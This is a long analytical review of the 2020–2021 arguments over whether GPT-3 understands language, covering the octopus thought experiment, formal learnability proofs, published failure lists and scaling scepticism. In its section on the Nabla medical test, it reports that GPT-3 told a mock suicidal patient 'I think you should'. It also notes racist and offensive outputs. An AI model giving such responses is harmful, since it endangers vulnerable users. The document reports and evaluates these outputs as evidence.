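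Michael finds this answer unconvincing, and with good reason. The model doesn't need to be told what a test is for, because it is already penalised for predicting the wrong token after "must return", and the way to avoid the penalty is to work out what the function does. Code also contains less obvious clues. A program that looks up the seventh item in a list normally has a list of at least seven items, which hints at arithmetic even where no test mentions it. If this counts as grounding, then ordinary text prediction on GitHub's code is already partly grounded, and Bender and Koller's conclusion no longer applies to it.

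Michael's colour example extends the point to English. Suppose the octopus has learned from the messages how every colour word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool, and from vivid to washed-out, without having seen any colours. It then swims to the surface, and A shows it what "light", "warm" and "vivid" look like, along with their opposites. The octopus can now pick out lavender, though nobody has ever shown it anything lavender, so it must have learned part of the word's meaning from the messages.

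Bender conceded something close to this in the chat. She wrote that language has so much structure that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle combine the two to "get a long ways". The dispute is then about how small the toehold can be. In a modest example, Branwen reports that a user got GPT-3 to match emoji with plausible hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on a screen. The model had only connected one piece of text with another, but a screen can turn the code into actual colour, so very little had to be added to the text.

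Text is a distorted record of the world, however. People mention black sheep more readily than white ones because white sheep are unremarkable, so how often a phrase appears is a poor guide to how common the thing is. Michael also doubts that a language model gives true statements any special status. It may store what encyclopedias commonly report, what most people believe and what American schools teach, which all overlap with the truth but don't match it. Someone who wants true answers still has to define what counts as true and find a way to ask for it. A system that only reads also cannot run experiments, and may mistake a habit among writers for a rule about the world.

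### The octopus as a scientist

*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), by the University of Toronto computer science teacher Michael Guerzhoy, compares the octopus to early astronomers. They at first had no idea why the planets moved as they did, but they tried out theories and eventually found good ones. Guerzhoy argues that the octopus could likewise consider every possible account of life above the sea and choose the simplest that explained the messages. He grants that the octopus, unlike the astronomers, cannot influence which observations it gets, and that this might affect how fast it finds the right account.

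Copernicus's first sun-centred models predicted the planets less accurately than the best earth-centred models, which achieved their accuracy by adding circles upon circles. An octopus that cared only about predicting the next message, and not about simplicity, might have kept the earth-centred models. Whether a real language model learns something like the simpler theory depends on its design and training, and the definition of form can't settle it.

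Guerzhoy also suggests how the octopus might begin to work out what words mean. It feels the tides, so it could look for words whose use rises and falls with them. Even without such help, it might recognise a physical or mathematical constant such as π. As evidence that such learning is possible, Guerzhoy cites small language models that learned to add whole numbers from text, contrary to the prediction in Bender and Koller's appendix.

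The comparison is imperfect because astronomers could see the planets, whereas the octopus has only other people's messages about things it has never encountered. Addition is also an unusually favourable case. Nearly everything one needs to know about the number eight is how it relates to other numbers, and text can state those relations completely. Success with sums therefore shows that text can teach some meanings, including ones that Bender and Koller thought it could not, but it is weaker evidence that text can teach the meaning of words for physical objects, such as "coconut".

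In 2023 Bender offered a new version of the thought experiment with a human learner, described in Bender's later slides as an update to the octopus. *trip to library* (2025), a blog post, reprints the opening, in which a learner who knows no Thai can use any book in the National Library of Thailand except those with pictures or writing in other languages. Bjarnason (2023), in *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand*, quoted the essay's intended lesson about language models, that all they have is "knowledge of distribution of linguistic form".

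Most people would find the library hopeless, but it is unclear whether this tells us much about machines. A person would read only a tiny fraction of the books and forget most of the patterns. But a person already knows that a week has seven days and might recognise a list of the days' names, an advantage that an untrained network lacks.

### What one can prove about assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalised the argument about unit tests in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagine a learner that can ask an oracle, any finite number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. This gives the learner more help than real text would, since text contains only the assertions that people happened to write. The learner must assign each expression a representation. It succeeds if, for any two expressions and any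 context chosen afterwards, comparing the representations always shows correctly whether the expressions have the same value in that context, without consulting the oracle again.

Whether it can succeed depends on the language. In some languages, an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, a property Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Simple arithmetic is like this, since 2 + 6 is always 8. For these languages, assertions are enough. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the expression in question, and represents the expression by the position of the first match. If the first string equal to 2 + 6 is "8", then the first string equal to 5 + 3 is also "8", so the two expressions correctly get the same representation.

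The method can fail, though, when a name can have different values in different places, as it can in most programming languages. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a secret number *M*, which may be infinite. Each program contains a finite number *n* and a function that returns "true" if *n* is less than *M*. The learner has to represent this function and the word "true" so that later comparing the two representations gives the right answer for every *n*.

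Suppose the learner asks about values of *n* up to 1,000, and the oracle replies every time that the function equals "true". *M* might be infinite, in which case the two are always equal, or it might be 1,001, in which case they differ whenever *n* is 1,001 or more. The learner receives the same answers in both cases, so it gives the same representations and must be wrong in one of them. The same problem arises however high the learner's questions go, so no procedure that stops after finitely many questions works for the whole family.

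The proof is sound, but it gives Bender and Koller less support than its title suggests. The result depends on requiring perfect answers for infinitely many cases. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find *M* quickly by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. They also note that their definition allows no errors, whereas people make mistakes in languages they understand. They add that the impossibility would remain even if the expressions' values were the speakers' intents and the oracle answered questions about those. The obstacle therefore seems to be that a finite number of clues cannot determine an infinite amount of information, which would also limit a learner that could see and touch things.

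Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder to learn than code, because the meaning of a word like "that" depends on the surroundings as well as the text. They acknowledge that they have proved nothing about natural languages. But their theorems show that whether meaning can be learned from text alone can depend on the language, so knowing that a model was trained only on text is not enough to decide the question.

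### Do words need contact with things?

Two replies from philosophy and cognitive science reject the definition of meaning instead. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning arises largely from conceptual role, or how a concept relates to others in the mind. To know what "checkmate" means, for example, is to know how it relates to kings, attacks, legal moves and the end of the game. Nobody learns the word by being shown a checkmate without those relations. A language model might acquire much of this from text. Piantadosi and Hill add that finding out whether it has done so requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, because its training data and objective are not enough to tell. Later experiments on models' internal representations began to do this.

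In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller accept that a network's internal states reflect some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar. But a relation between words and further structure is still not meaning as they define it, because it leaves out what people use language for. They make a similar argument about machine translation. Some systems had begun to translate between two languages after training on text in each, without any paired translations. Bender and Koller write that if these ever became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding.

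That reply is consistent, but it weakens the argument as evidence about AGI. Each time a model does something that seemed to need meaning, a defender of the argument can decide that the task never needed it. This preserves the definition but leaves fewer tasks that a system without meaning cannot do.

Many philosophers hold that a word's reference depends on its history in a community as well as on what is in the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other English speakers had settled what the word refers to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the strings in a model's training data have such histories, which may be enough for the model's words to refer as well. The octopus's "coconut" could then refer to coconuts even though the octopus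 has never seen one.

If this is right, premise 3 describes the training data too narrowly, because it leaves out where the words came from. But a recording of Putnam's voice also contains words with a history, and few would say the recording refers to elms. So the reply needs to explain what makes a system a user of the language. It also gives the octopus very little practical help, since someone who can refer to elms but can't recognise them couldn't choose one to plant.

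The two replies mostly bear on different parts of Bender and Koller's definition. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), distinguish what an expression means in a language from what a speaker means by it on a given occasion. Inherited reference could give a model's words the first kind of meaning, but it would not give the model an intention to communicate anything. By Bender and Koller's definition, understanding requires recovering someone else's intent, which can be done well without having intents of one's own.

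### When the training data are no longer only text

The argument assumes a system trained only to predict text, as GPT-3 was in 2020. Developers also adjust later systems using people's judgements of their answers, and many of these systems train on images paired with descriptions. Bender (2025) still refers to "GPT-3 et al", whose "only input is form", when summarising the argument. This fairly describes the original GPT-3, but not the systems most people were using by 2025.

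Bender and Koller had excluded such cases from their argument. They wrote that if a developer adds data connecting text to something else, a system can conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represent people's intents. Their examples included photographs and conversations with a record of whether the speakers succeeded in communicating. Human feedback resembles the second example, because a person who asks for a short summary and marks down a long one tells the developers something about the intent behind the request.

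It doesn't follow that later systems understand what they write. A few million ratings might contain very little information about intents, and a model can learn to produce text its raters like without grasping what they want. But this is now a question of degree, which an argument from the definition of form can't settle. A group of Stanford researchers led by Christopher Potts had reached a similar position in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large models. They found it far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not, and concluded that scepticism about future models "may be premature".

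## Published lists of GPT-3's mistakes (July–August 2020)

Bender and Koller argued mainly from definitions and had tested only GPT-2. Other critics questioned GPT-3 itself and published its mistakes. Their lists are the best-known evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, and they started an argument about what a language model's wrong answer proves.

### Lacker's questions

Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access to GPT-3, published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* in July 2020. In a Turing test, a judge puts written questions to a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Lacker started every session with OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which contained five questions on American life expectancy, presidents and baseball, each answered correctly in a full sentence.

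GPT-3 did well on trivia. It correctly answered that Thomas Jefferson was president in 1801, that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio, and that Capablanca beat Lasker to become world chess champion. Lacker thought it was probably better than people at this sort of question. It also correctly said how many eyes a giraffe has, but Lacker suspected that some web page had mentioned this, so he asked about facts too dull for anyone to write down, such as which of two objects is heavier. GPT-3 got four pairs out of five right, but said that a pencil is heavier than a toaster.

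GPT-3 did worse on questions with no sensible answer. In its answers, a blade of grass and the sun each had one eye, and a quoit contained three bonks. The president of the United States was given as Queen Elizabeth I in 1600, James I in 1620 and William Penn in 1700. Lacker found the presidents fascinating because they were all prominent political figures of about the right date, with some authority over what became the United States. GPT-3 had apparently connected each year with the right sort of person, but its answers did not reflect that the country did not exist yet.

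GPT-3 also lost track of objects. Lacker described a box containing a marble and a paper clip, added a pencil, took out the marble, and asked what was left. GPT-3 answered "A paper clip", omitting the pencil. It made the same mistake when the box had held two shoes and Lacker removed one. When the box held two pencils and he swapped one for a frog, GPT-3 mentioned only the frog. Lacker compared this to a limited short-term memory. GPT-3 could also write a correct line of code to reverse a list, but when he gave it a list of eight numbers to reverse, it put them in the wrong order.

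Lacker warned that a different prompt could change the results drastically. Every question in his prompt has a confident answer, so the most likely continuation is another confident answer, whatever the question. The mistakes about eyes and presidents therefore have two possible explanations. Either GPT-3 could not distinguish sense from nonsense, or it could but the prompt did not elicit that ability.

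### "GPT-3, Bloviator"

The best-known list came out in August, in Marcus and Davis's article *GPT-3, Bloviator*. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts. The article gives one failure under each of six headings: biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning; keeping track of objects and people; and non sequiturs.

In the biological example, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you can't smell anything because of a cold, and you are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In the physical example, a dining table is too wide to go through a doorway. In GPT-3's continuation, you remove the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking off the top half. Marcus and Davis pointed out that people would normally tip the table on its side or take its legs off, and that a table saw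 is built into a bench and can't cut a door that is still standing. In the social example, a lawyer due in court finds that his suit trousers are stained, but he has a clean and stylish French bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears the bathing suit to court, and a bailiff escorts him in.

Marcus and Davis thought these mistakes had a common cause. Like Bender and Koller, they argued that GPT-3 learns only how words relate to other words. In their view, it writes "You are now dead" because similar phrases often follow sentences about drinking something one can't smell, and it never infers that grape juice is a drink. They compared the process to cutting and pasting text from its training data, with variations.

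Marcus and Davis could not look inside the model, so this was a hypothesis, but results they left out of the article support it better than the grape juice result alone. They had tried the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. At temperature 0, the story ended badly with every liquid, including grape juice. The three substitutes put the drinker in hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked those answers as successes. At a more random setting, GPT-3 wrote that the drink with bleach in it "tastes OK", while grape juice made the drinker very sick a few days later. The general shape of the story seems to have influenced GPT-3's ending more than the liquid did.

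Some of these mistakes could also be read as reasonable guesses about how a story would continue. Writers don't usually mention that a character has a cold and can't smell his drink unless something is wrong with the drink, so a person asked to continue the story might also guess that the grape juice was bad, or at least that something unpleasant was coming. The bathing suit prompt has the same problem as Bender and Koller's bear, since a story that dwells on how clean, stylish and expensive the suit is sounds like the start of a comedy. The answer about the table and the door is harder to excuse in this way, because nothing in that prompt calls for a table saw.

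### The full record of 157 runs

The article linked to a complete list of the 157 test runs, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, in which Marcus and Davis commented on each result. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports about 80 distinct prompts, almost all run at two settings. One setting was temperature 0. The other, which Summers-Stay preferred, used a temperature of 0.7, excluded the least probable tokens, and penalised tokens that had already appeared often.

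Marcus and Davis called a continuation a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly right or barely possible. The totals were 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. Sorting their gradings by setting gives a rather different picture:

| Setting | Successes | Flawed | Failures | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 48 | 5 | 29 | 82 |
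| Summers-Stay's settings | 23 | 11 | 41 | 75 |
| Both | 71 | 16 | 70 | 157 |

The success rate was 59% at temperature 0 and 31% at the other setting, on nearly the same prompts. The second setting produced some of the worst non sequiturs, including one that begins with a party guest stirring his lemonade with a cigarette and ends up describing the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. A penalty on repeated tokens pushes a model towards new words, and so perhaps towards new subjects. At temperature 0, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which was counted as a success. The article printed the cremation version. It also printed the response about sawing the door, without mentioning that GPT-3 had sensibly suggested taking the table apart at the other setting.

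These percentages do not measure how often GPT-3 failed at common sense in general. Marcus and Davis deliberately wrote prompts that would be difficult for the language technology of the time. They then tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, the text adventure game, and discarded those that got reasonable answers, without recording how many. They disclosed this, called the totals "essentially meaningless", and asked researchers not to use the list to measure progress, though people reran some of the prompts on later models.

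The screening made GPT-3 look worse than the full set of prompts would have, but it was a crude filter. AI Dungeon's developers had fine-tuned its model on adventure stories, and Gwern Branwen reports that the game used the older GPT-2 to answer the first message of a custom session, to stop people from using it as a back door to GPT-3. Some prompts may therefore have been kept or discarded because of GPT-2's answers. When Summers-Stay gave the retained prompts to GPT-3 directly, nearly half the runs succeeded.

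The article left out some successes that would have been hard to dismiss. In one prompt, a hotel keeper gives directions to a bridge and adds that anyone who reaches Gloucester, the town with a huge stone Masonic lodge, has gone too far. The walker later stops paying attention, looks up and sees a granite building with a Masonic sign. At temperature 0, GPT-3 completed the passage with the conclusion that the walker is in Gloucester and has gone too far. Marcus and Davis called this one of its more impressive results.

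Marcus and Davis were more cautious about another success. The prompt described a photograph supposedly showing Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, with Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928, and GPT-3 concluded that the photograph was a fake. They warned against assuming that it had compared the dates. They had some reason for caution, because in a similar puzzle at the other setting, GPT-3 dated a photograph of the composer Erik Satie to 1926, a year after the death date given in the prompt.

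Some of the gradings are open to dispute:

- A diner has cold soup and no spoon, and after a failed attempt with his glasses he asks a neighbour to share one. Marcus and Davis marked this a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. It would be rude, but it is a solution.
- A sparrow has nested on a sack of flour, and GPT-3 has the baker wait until the eggs hatch. They marked this a success, although few people who want to bake bread would wait so long.
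- An eight-inch plate has to go into a twelve-inch box. GPT-3 wrote that the box was too small and that it would need a lot of packing material to fill the empty space. They marked this a success too, although the two statements contradict each other.
- Four children scare off a bear and still have a leaking tent. At both settings GPT-3 got the tent right and then added an empty remark about the story. One counted as a success and the other as a failure.
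- Charlie is rude to Bob, who paid for his education, and Bob says he will take action. They marked this a failure, with the comment "What action could Bob take?" He could stop paying for things, for a start.

Some of these judgements are too harsh and others too lenient, so another grader might well have reached similar totals. But they show how much a mark depends on the grader when a task has no single right answer.

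Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a prompt about jury selection in which 60 people are called and 38 released, "resulting in a jury of". GPT-3 first produced a stray page number, then a jury of twelve, then a remainder of forty-two. Marcus and Davis found that they had accidentally left a space at the end of the prompt. When they removed it, a change a person would not see, GPT-3 gave the correct figure, 22. They attributed the errors to how GPT-3 divides text into tokens. A word's token usually includes the space before it, so it is unusual for the next word to begin after a prompt that already ends in a space.

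### Floridi and Chiriatti's three tests

Later in 2020 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti gave GPT-3 one test each in mathematics, meaning and ethics. It solved *x* + 4 = 10 but answered 50000 for *x* + 40000 = 100000. When they asked how many feet fit in a shoe, it wrote a dialogue in which a man tells a boy the answer is ten. When they asked what it thought of Black people, it produced racist remarks. Floridi and Chiriatti said that GPT-3 was not designed to pass such tests, and that seeing it as the beginning of general AI was "merely uninformed science fiction".

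*Imitating Imitation*, a reply to their article, found several faults with the shoe question. The prompt had no capital letter at the start and a stray quotation mark at the end, so it looked like the end of a line of dialogue in a story, and GPT-3 continued the story. The much weaker GPT-2 also wrote dialogue when given the same text. When the prompt was laid out as a question followed by the word "Answer", GPT-2 replied "One" and attributed this to the journalist H. L. Mencken. Floridi and Chiriatti had not reported their settings or number of attempts, so readers couldn't tell whether the dialogue was typical.

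The equation is better evidence, because OpenAI had measured the same weakness on many sums. GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, 25% of four-digit ones and 10% of five-digit ones, a pattern that a single wrong answer could not have shown. *Imitating Imitation* also made a point that Floridi and Chiriatti had missed. GPT-3 had learned more than a list of answers, because it got most three-digit sums right even though very few of them appear in its training text. The racist remarks were a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use the model, but they are little evidence of how capable it was, because a highly intelligent system could produce them too.

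### The dispute over prompts

Branwen's general reply to lists like these was that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. If GPT-3 answers a hard question well, it must have the ability to do so. A bad answer may show only that the prompt did not work, as Sabeti also concluded from his story openings. Branwen therefore cared about whether any prompt worked. He compared critics to a psychologist who takes seriously the IQ score of a child who dislikes him, though the child could easily have done badly on purpose. A high score would be stronger evidence, because it is hard to do well on such a test by accident.

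Lacker's nonsense questions were a good test of this view. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, added an introduction and two examples to the prompt. The introduction described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then gave that reply to the question about bonks and quoits. However, the model gave "yo" a probability of only 36%, compared with 17.5% for the next most likely option, which led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks. It would give the "yo be real" reply every time at temperature 0, but only about a third of the time at temperature 1.

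Cammarata had not tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Sabeti tested the idea more thoroughly in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, using a longer list of examples and keeping the temperature at 0. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including how many eyes a foot has and how much red weighs, and accepted only one, about the volume of a square. It also accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions. Most of those it rejected were unanswerable, such as what Cleopatra ate on the day she met Caesar.

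This is strong evidence against the idea that GPT-3 had no way to tell sense from nonsense. The same prompt worked for dozens of new questions, so Sabeti was not just rewording each question until the answer came out right. But he had to repair the prompt once, after GPT-3 rejected a question about how a hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, which fixed the problem.

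He then rewrote some of the nonsense examples as eight sensible questions with similar wording. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Where do people learn to play piano?", apparently because the prompt had a nonsense question about rocks learning the piano. Sabeti left all eight out of his totals. Including them lowers the share of sensible questions accepted from 81% to 70%, although he had chosen them to be difficult. Davis (2022) later suspected that a similar prompt separated ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Sabeti's rewrites suggest something similar, and also that resemblance to the bad examples played a part.

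Marcus and Davis had expected the objection about prompts. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* they reported that GPT-3 answered the grape juice question correctly when a long introduction explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others harmless, and offered a choice between the two. They replied that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. Someone who already knows that grape juice is safe can keep rewording the question until GPT-3 gives that answer, but someone trying to find out whether a mixture is safe doesn't know which answer to stop at.

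The reply also exposes a gap in Branwen's principle, because one good answer proves the presence of knowledge only if a lucky guess was unlikely. The grape-juice question had only two possible answers, so a random guess would be right half the time, and random guesses on ten different wordings would have a 99.9% chance of being right at least once. The answer "a safe mixture" therefore does not prove knowledge. A lucky guess was very unlikely for the answer about Gloucester, since there were countless other ways to continue the story.

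Summers-Stay, who had run the experiments, compared GPT-3 to a dedicated improvising actor who never breaks character and knows the world only from books. Marcus and Davis quoted this as a reason not to trust GPT-3, since nobody should take medical advice from an actor playing a doctor. The comparison also supports Branwen's argument, because an actor who plays a fool convincingly may know the right answer, and you would have to give him a different part to find out.

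### Having an ability and being reliable

Much of the dispute came from confusing whether GPT-3 can do a task at its best, under good conditions, with how reliably it does the task under the conditions in which people will use it.

A critic and an enthusiast can post honest screenshots of the same model and draw opposite conclusions because they tried a different number of times. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time, and that its attempts are independent. A critic who tries once has a 60% chance of seeing a failure, while an enthusiast who tries 20 times has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.6^20) of seeing at least one success.

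A list of failures, like a list of successes, does not show how often the model is right. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 60 independent attempts, so a patient critic could fill a page with its errors. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, especially at temperature 0, and different wordings may share whatever feature caused the mistake.

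Marcus and Davis had 75 prompts run at two settings. By their gradings, GPT-3 succeeded at least once on 50 of them, but both times on only 18. Someone looking for ability would count the 50, while someone deciding whether to rely on the answers would care more about the 18.

Unreliability matters less when someone can check the results. If a program is right 40% of the time and its user can test each attempt, for example by running a short piece of code, 20 attempts will nearly always produce something usable. The same program is close to useless if the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Long tasks are harder still, because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

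Branwen, Cammarata and Sabeti had shown that GPT-3 could do several things that its failures seemed to rule out. Sabeti also showed that one prompt could make it fairly good at one of them, but none of the three showed that an ordinary user would get dependable answers on all kinds of tasks. Lacker, and Marcus and Davis, had shown that it often went wrong with simple or natural prompts, but they had not established how often. Their findings supported the warning in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that "you can never really trust what it says", but not the article's stronger claim that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world, because a model that had some such sense and used it erratically would have made many of the same mistakes.

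## Scaling as the wrong route: LeCun, Mitchell and others (October 2020–2021)

The lists of mistakes did not show whether a larger model would stop making them. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, thought that larger language models would not lead to intelligent machines either way. In a Facebook post on 27 October 2020, he compared scaling them to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". Such planes might beat altitude records, he wrote, but going to the moon would take "a completely different approach".

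Most of the post was about GPT-3 itself. According to The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020), LeCun found the model entertaining and "perhaps mildly useful as a creative help", but poor at answering questions and holding a conversation, and said other approaches did both better. Robitzki's *The "Godfather of AI" Just Trashed GPT-3* quotes him as writing that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of large language models. In another passage, quoted in Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post*, he called GPT-3's knowledge of the world "very shallow and disconnected from the underlying reality".

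Almost all the evidence LeCun cited is about GPT-3's poor conversation, so it does little to support his moon comparison, which is about all of GPT-3's successors.

### The Nabla test

That evidence came from Nabla, a French medical technology company. Two of its founders had worked with LeCun at Facebook, and he had read drafts of its report. Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, in *Doctor GPT-3*, tried the model on six kinds of medical work, which they ranked roughly from least to most sensitive:

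- **Appointments.** GPT-3 could handle a simple booking. But one patient gave a 6 pm limit, and a few messages later GPT-3 suggested 7 pm.
- **Insurance.** The prompt included a four-page table of benefits, with a patient charge of $10 for an X-ray and $20 for an MRI scan. GPT-3 found the charge for the X-ray but could not add up the charges for several examinations.
- **Mental health support.** Some replies were friendly and one was dangerous.
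- **Medical documents.** Its summaries oversimplified dangerously and confused causes with consequences.
- **Medical questions.** It gave right and wrong answers in equally fluent prose, with no references for a doctor to check.
- **Diagnosis.** It ignored a girl's fever, which pointed to an infection of the sinuses between the eyes, and mentioned a rash she did not have. In another case it missed a blood clot in the lungs.

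The Register's *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020) describes the exchange that made headlines, in which a mock patient who felt very bad asked whether to commit suicide and GPT-3 answered, "I think you should." When another message said only that the writer felt sad, GPT-3 suggested taking a walk, seeing a friend and recycling old gadgets. The experiment involved no real patients, and Nabla had no plans to release the chatbot.

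The team published a few conversations for each task but not the number it ran, so the report gives no error rates. At a temperature of 0.9, the same input produced two opposite answers, so a single reply at that setting may not be typical. These limitations hardly matter for a medical product, since encouraging even one patient in a thousand to commit suicide would be unacceptable. OpenAI's guidelines already listed diagnosis as an unsupported use.

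The test is much weaker evidence about the route to general intelligence, because it covered one model with no medical training and did not compare it with a smaller or larger one. Riera and colleagues themselves had "no doubt" that language models would improve quickly. LeCun could accept that, because the aeroplanes in his analogy also kept flying higher. To support his argument, he needed a reason to think the improvement would stop short of general intelligence.

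### Why an aeroplane can't reach the moon

The moon comparison restates an older argument that progress on a measure need not be progress towards a goal. Mind Matters (2020) reports that an interviewee whom VentureBeat quoted in June 2020 made a similar point about tall buildings. A country can spend more money to build a bigger one, but nobody else worries about falling behind. The interviewee expected other researchers to use large language models without thinking that they "fundamentally change progress in AI".

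Aeroplanes cannot keep climbing because wings and jet engines need air, and there is almost none beyond a certain height. No one could have worked this out from a graph of altitude records alone. So the comparison is persuasive only if language models also depend on something that will run out before they reach general intelligence. In his post, LeCun suggested one candidate, the shallowness of the knowledge in text, but he did not show that it would stop progress.

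### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), of the Santa Fe Institute, asks why people keep expecting human-level AI too soon. She begins with the history. In 1958 the US Navy expected an early neural network, the perceptron, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious. Two years later, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. Disappointment led to funding cuts in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. More recently, several companies promised self-driving cars by 2020. Mitchell blames the overconfidence partly on four fallacies.

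The first is to assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards something more general. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this assumption the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle to such progress was always common sense.

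This is a good objection to Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but it applies less clearly to GPT-3, which did many different tasks without retraining. Calling the inference a fallacy also shows only that an impressive result need not be a step towards general intelligence. Some are, and finding out which requires looking at the particular system.

The second fallacy is to assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. Walking down a crowded pavement takes us little thought, but the abilities behind it evolved over a very long time. Mitchell cites Gary Marcus's example of charades, which requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. But the point also helps the optimists, because if chess and Go were easier for machines than people had assumed, much professional work might be too. How much this matters depends on whether general intelligence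 is defined to include physical skills.

Mitchell takes the name of her third fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", and suggested that they use names like "G0034" instead and then try to convince people that the programs understood anything. Mitchell extends this to words such as "learning" and to the names of tests. A program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by using statistical shortcuts in the questions, and newspapers then report that computers read better than people. Her warning seems right, and is useful for few-shot "learning" too, but it gives a reason to distrust the evidence for progress without showing that there has been none.

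The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research suggesting that people build even abstract concepts on bodily experience, and that reasoning is closely tied to emotion and social life. She uses it to argue against the idea that a computer as powerful as a brain needs only the right software to match human intelligence. The research is good evidence about how human intelligence works, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine could do the same tasks in another way.

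The historical record is perhaps her best evidence, since forecasters who have been wrong for sixty years deserve some distrust. But their failures can be explained in different ways. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1998 that AI research had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years because computers were too weak. He expected affordable machines with roughly the power of a human brain in the 2020s. If he was right, the early failures are weak evidence about what much larger networks can do.

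Mitchell was also more cautious than LeCun about scaling. She wrote that researchers still disagreed over whether more layers and data could produce understanding or whether "something more fundamental is missing". She gave no date for human-level AI and listed how to measure progress towards it as an open question.

### Hinton's joke and Pesenti's warning

Mitchell's examples of the fourth fallacy include a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, often named alongside LeCun as a founder of deep learning. Hinton said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take human-level resources. He noted that the brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks then had only billions, but he was "sure the hardware people will fix that".

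His best-known comment on GPT-3, quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, is a joke that projecting the model's progress forward gives "just 4.398 trillion parameters" as the answer to life, the universe and everything. That number is 2 to the power of 42, and 42 is the answer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The joke may mock people who extrapolate from graphs, or it may express an enthusiast's amusement at how well extrapolation was working, but it is too ironic to count as a position. His serious remarks were more favourable to scaling than LeCun's, and Fortune (2023) quoted his view that AI systems were "very close to it now" and would become much more intelligent than people.

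Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, also criticised GPT-3, but his concern was its release, which has no bearing on how far off general intelligence was. In July 2020 he posted offensive tweets that GPT-3 had written from one-word prompts such as "women". AIhub reproduces his comment that the model was "surprising and creative" but unsafe because of harmful biases. He wanted more progress on responsible AI before companies put such models into products.

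### Do larger models gain new abilities?

A more detailed argument came from an enthusiastic user of language models. The blogger nostalgebraist, or nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, had run a chatbot on a series of ever larger models and had read tens of thousands of samples of their writing. The essay dates from July 2021, though nost published it, unfinished, that November. It divides the case for scaling into four claims:

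1. More computing power and data will keep reducing a language model's prediction error.
2. This may continue until only the truly unpredictable part of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably more intelligent.

Nost accepted the first three and doubted the fourth, because most of the abilities people care about might come only with the last tiny reduction in error. Reaching them might then take a hundred more tenfold increases in scale, which nobody could afford.

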